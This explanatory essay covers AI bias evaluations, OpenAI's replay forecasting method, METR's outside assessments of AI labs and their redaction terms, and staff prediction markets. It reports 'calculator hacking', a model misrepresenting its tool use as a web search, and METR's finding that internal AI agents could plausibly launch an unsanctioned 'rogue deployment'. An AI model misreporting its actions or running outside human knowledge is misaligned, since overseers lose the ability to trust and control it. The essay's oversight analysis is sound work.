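OpenAI's political bias evaluation, from October, has about 500 prompts on 100 political topics, worded from neutral to heavily charged in either direction. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones, and that charged liberal prompts biased answers more than charged conservative ones. In many offices, an employee would have found it awkward to raise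 that last result from memory, but the evaluation presented it as a measurement rather than someone's opinion.

Anthropic's November test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same thing from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a policy. It includes requests for humour, so it could catch the joke about one party's leader. A grader compares the two answers for depth, willingness to help and acknowledgement of other views. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic released the test publicly, so rivals and critics can rerun it. The company has since reported results for later models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in their system cards.

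These tests reduce the courage staff need to report slant, but proposing the tests takes some courage too. An employee who asks for a test of slant against conservatives may reveal as much about herself as one who reports a slanted joke. Staff also have to decide what counts as fair. A model that gives equal space to both sides of a settled factual question will do well on some measures of balance but badly on accuracy, and colleagues may disagree about which questions are settled. Both tests were built around American politics, so they would reveal little about how a model treats political parties in India.

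The choice of headline figure also affects how large a problem looks. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias, but most replies aren't about politics. If one in 100 is, up to 1% of political replies could be biased. And if ChatGPT answers 2.5 billion messages a day, roughly its volume in mid-2025, up to 250,000 replies a day could be biased.

Anthropic published a test on which two competitors did slightly better than its own models. This is mildly reassuring, but nobody outside the company can know whether it would have published the results if Claude had come last. A company can remove that doubt by announcing which tests will appear in its next system card before running them, so readers will notice if one is left out.

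### Replaying old conversations

In OpenAI's replay method, a new model answers messages that users sent to an old one, so the test depends less on anyone's idea of a good question. Unusually, the method also produces a forecast that can turn out wrong.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it behaved with real users, and also tested their replay method in hindsight on earlier GPT-5 releases. Across all these releases, including GPT-5.4, they could compare the method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, in 13 cases where a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The replay method got the direction of change right in 12 cases and the usual tests in seven. But over all 20 behaviours forecast for GPT-5.4, the replay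 method did no better on average than assuming nothing would change. Its worst miss for that model was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool to do sums while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2.

The researchers deserve credit for publishing a 21-fold error, and doing so makes their other results easier to believe. But the sample leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and temporary chats, where people may raise the things they least want on record. Someone at OpenAI also still chooses which behaviours to count.

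Outsiders could make that choice themselves if they had conversations to replay. OpenAI acknowledges that they generally don't, because users' conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share their chats. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. The method correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

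An outsider can use this check to find a large slant that a company's staff have agreed not to mention, without needing the company's permission or a list of approved topics. The check is too crude to settle whether a model is slightly biased.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

An evaluator who works with a company can see much more than the public can, but the company must agree to the terms. METR, the nonprofit that criticised Anthropic's staff survey, worked under several sets of terms in 2026.

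METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's raw reasoning, along with private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made it very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval.

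Anthropic had more control over a shorter assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) based it mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team has six members, with company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require redactions.

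METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was its most thorough look inside the company that year. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent over eleven weeks on the assessment and held about fifteen interviews. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

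| METR's work in 2026 | Time | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company risk report | One-month assessment window | Remove or anonymise its own non-public information |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Ten business days of model access | Review and edit the summary |
| Pace of research at Anthropic | Over eleven weeks | Remove non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had |

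Readers of a redacted report have to trust the evaluator's judgement in place of the missing evidence, so it helps if the evaluator has examined each redaction. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR checked whether Anthropic's reasons for its redactions were sound, whether the redactions struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the company. It found the redactions small and justified. By contrast, when METR reviewed the February 2026 risk report, it didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence it had relied on.

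In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, doubts that trust in an evaluator's judgement is enough. She argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too new to have settled methods, and that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. Her point applies less strongly to a slanted joke or a leaked secret, which a company can usually show to the public without helping a competitor.

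Access allowed METR to catch a difference between what Anthropic wrote privately and what it published. In August 2026, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording contained nothing false, but it presented the uncertainty in the way that suited the company, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed.

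The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Most awkward defects fall outside this kind of review. For example, the risk report that METR examined in 2025 explicitly left out politically biased content because it was about sabotage by AI. METR did ask whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. That is a better question than most outside reviewers ask, but a company can answer it only for employees who spoke up. To learn about the others, an evaluator would have to choose the testers itself, interview them in confidence and keep their names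 from the company.

### Whether evaluators have something to lose

Evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to hold back criticism, much like testers who depend on it for a salary. In the four-company report, METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected the project's design and smaller judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

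Leaving out weak and irrelevant claims is normally good editing, but an evaluator who fears losing access will find more unflattering claims weak, perhaps without noticing. Readers could more easily judge whether this bias affected what METR left out if METR had also said how many flattering claims it dropped for the same reasons.

METR also let companies leave the project without anyone announcing it, until they approved the use of their private information. This can make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose evaluators assess 100 companies, 20 of which have a serious problem, and half of those 20 withdraw when they see their assessments going badly. The public then reads 90 reports, ten of which describe a serious problem, and concludes that about 11% of companies have one instead of 20%.

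Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be one. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that METR tolerates ties that would require an accountant to step aside from an audit, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it.

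The objection about authority is hard to answer, but the evidence on independence is more mixed. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, although it does accept large amounts of free use of their models. It also doesn't seem short of other funds, since METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. In November, a week after finishing eleven weeks as Anthropic's guest, METR said publicly that the company had understated something important. It would probably have said this more gently if access were its priority.

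The risk is therefore mainly about access, and a contract can reduce it. A company could agree to a fixed two-year term that it can't cut short because of an unwelcome finding, and to a public notice if either side ends the work early. Using two evaluators with separate agreements would also help, since neither could assume the other would stay quiet. A government can go further by demanding documents, which an evaluator can't do under any voluntary arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepted the redactions as a necessary compromise, but wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

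### Letting staff bet on the outcome

A company can also run a prediction market, where staff can profit from an unwelcome opinion by trading contracts that pay, say, $1 if a stated event happens. If a contract on whether the company will withdraw a model within 30 days of launch trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. A tester who thinks the model is worse than her colleagues admit can buy the contract without writing any criticism. She also doesn't have to name the defect, which helps if she only has a feeling that the model is slightly off.

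In a 2015 paper, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied internal prediction markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company. They found that the markets forecast better than the companies' own experts, with mean squared error (the average of the squared forecast errors) up to 25% lower. Most of the biases they found shrank over time as traders gained experience and weaker ones dropped out.

The most notable bias was optimism at Google. Earlier work co-written by Justin Wolfers found that it was concentrated in questions that Google's own staff could influence, such as whether a project would finish on time. New employees were more optimistic than others, and everyone was more optimistic on days when Google's share price rose. People who sat near each other also tended to trade alike, so their trades weren't independent opinions.

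Those findings are a warning for model testing, because Google's staff were too hopeful about questions like whether a launch will go well. A company can correct for this once it has a record of past prices and outcomes. If contracts that traded at 20 cents have paid out 30% of the time, the company should read a price of 20 cents on the next launch as a 30% chance.

Another problem with a market on a launch is that the company may act on the price. If a high price leads it to fix the defect, the model stays up and the traders who were right about the defect lose their money. Traders who foresee this won't buy, so the price will be too low. The usual remedy is to cancel all trades and return the stakes if the company delays or changes the release.

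Money also creates bad incentives. A tester who has bet on a failure has a reason not to report the bug that will cause it, and an executive can raise the market's forecast for her own feature by betting a few hundred dollars on it. Small prizes and a limit on each person's stake reduce both problems. Traders' names should also be hidden, because otherwise betting against a vice-president's feature carries the same social risk as signing a complaint about it. In a team of twenty, even an anonymous trade may be easy to trace, so the market should be open to everyone who has used the model.
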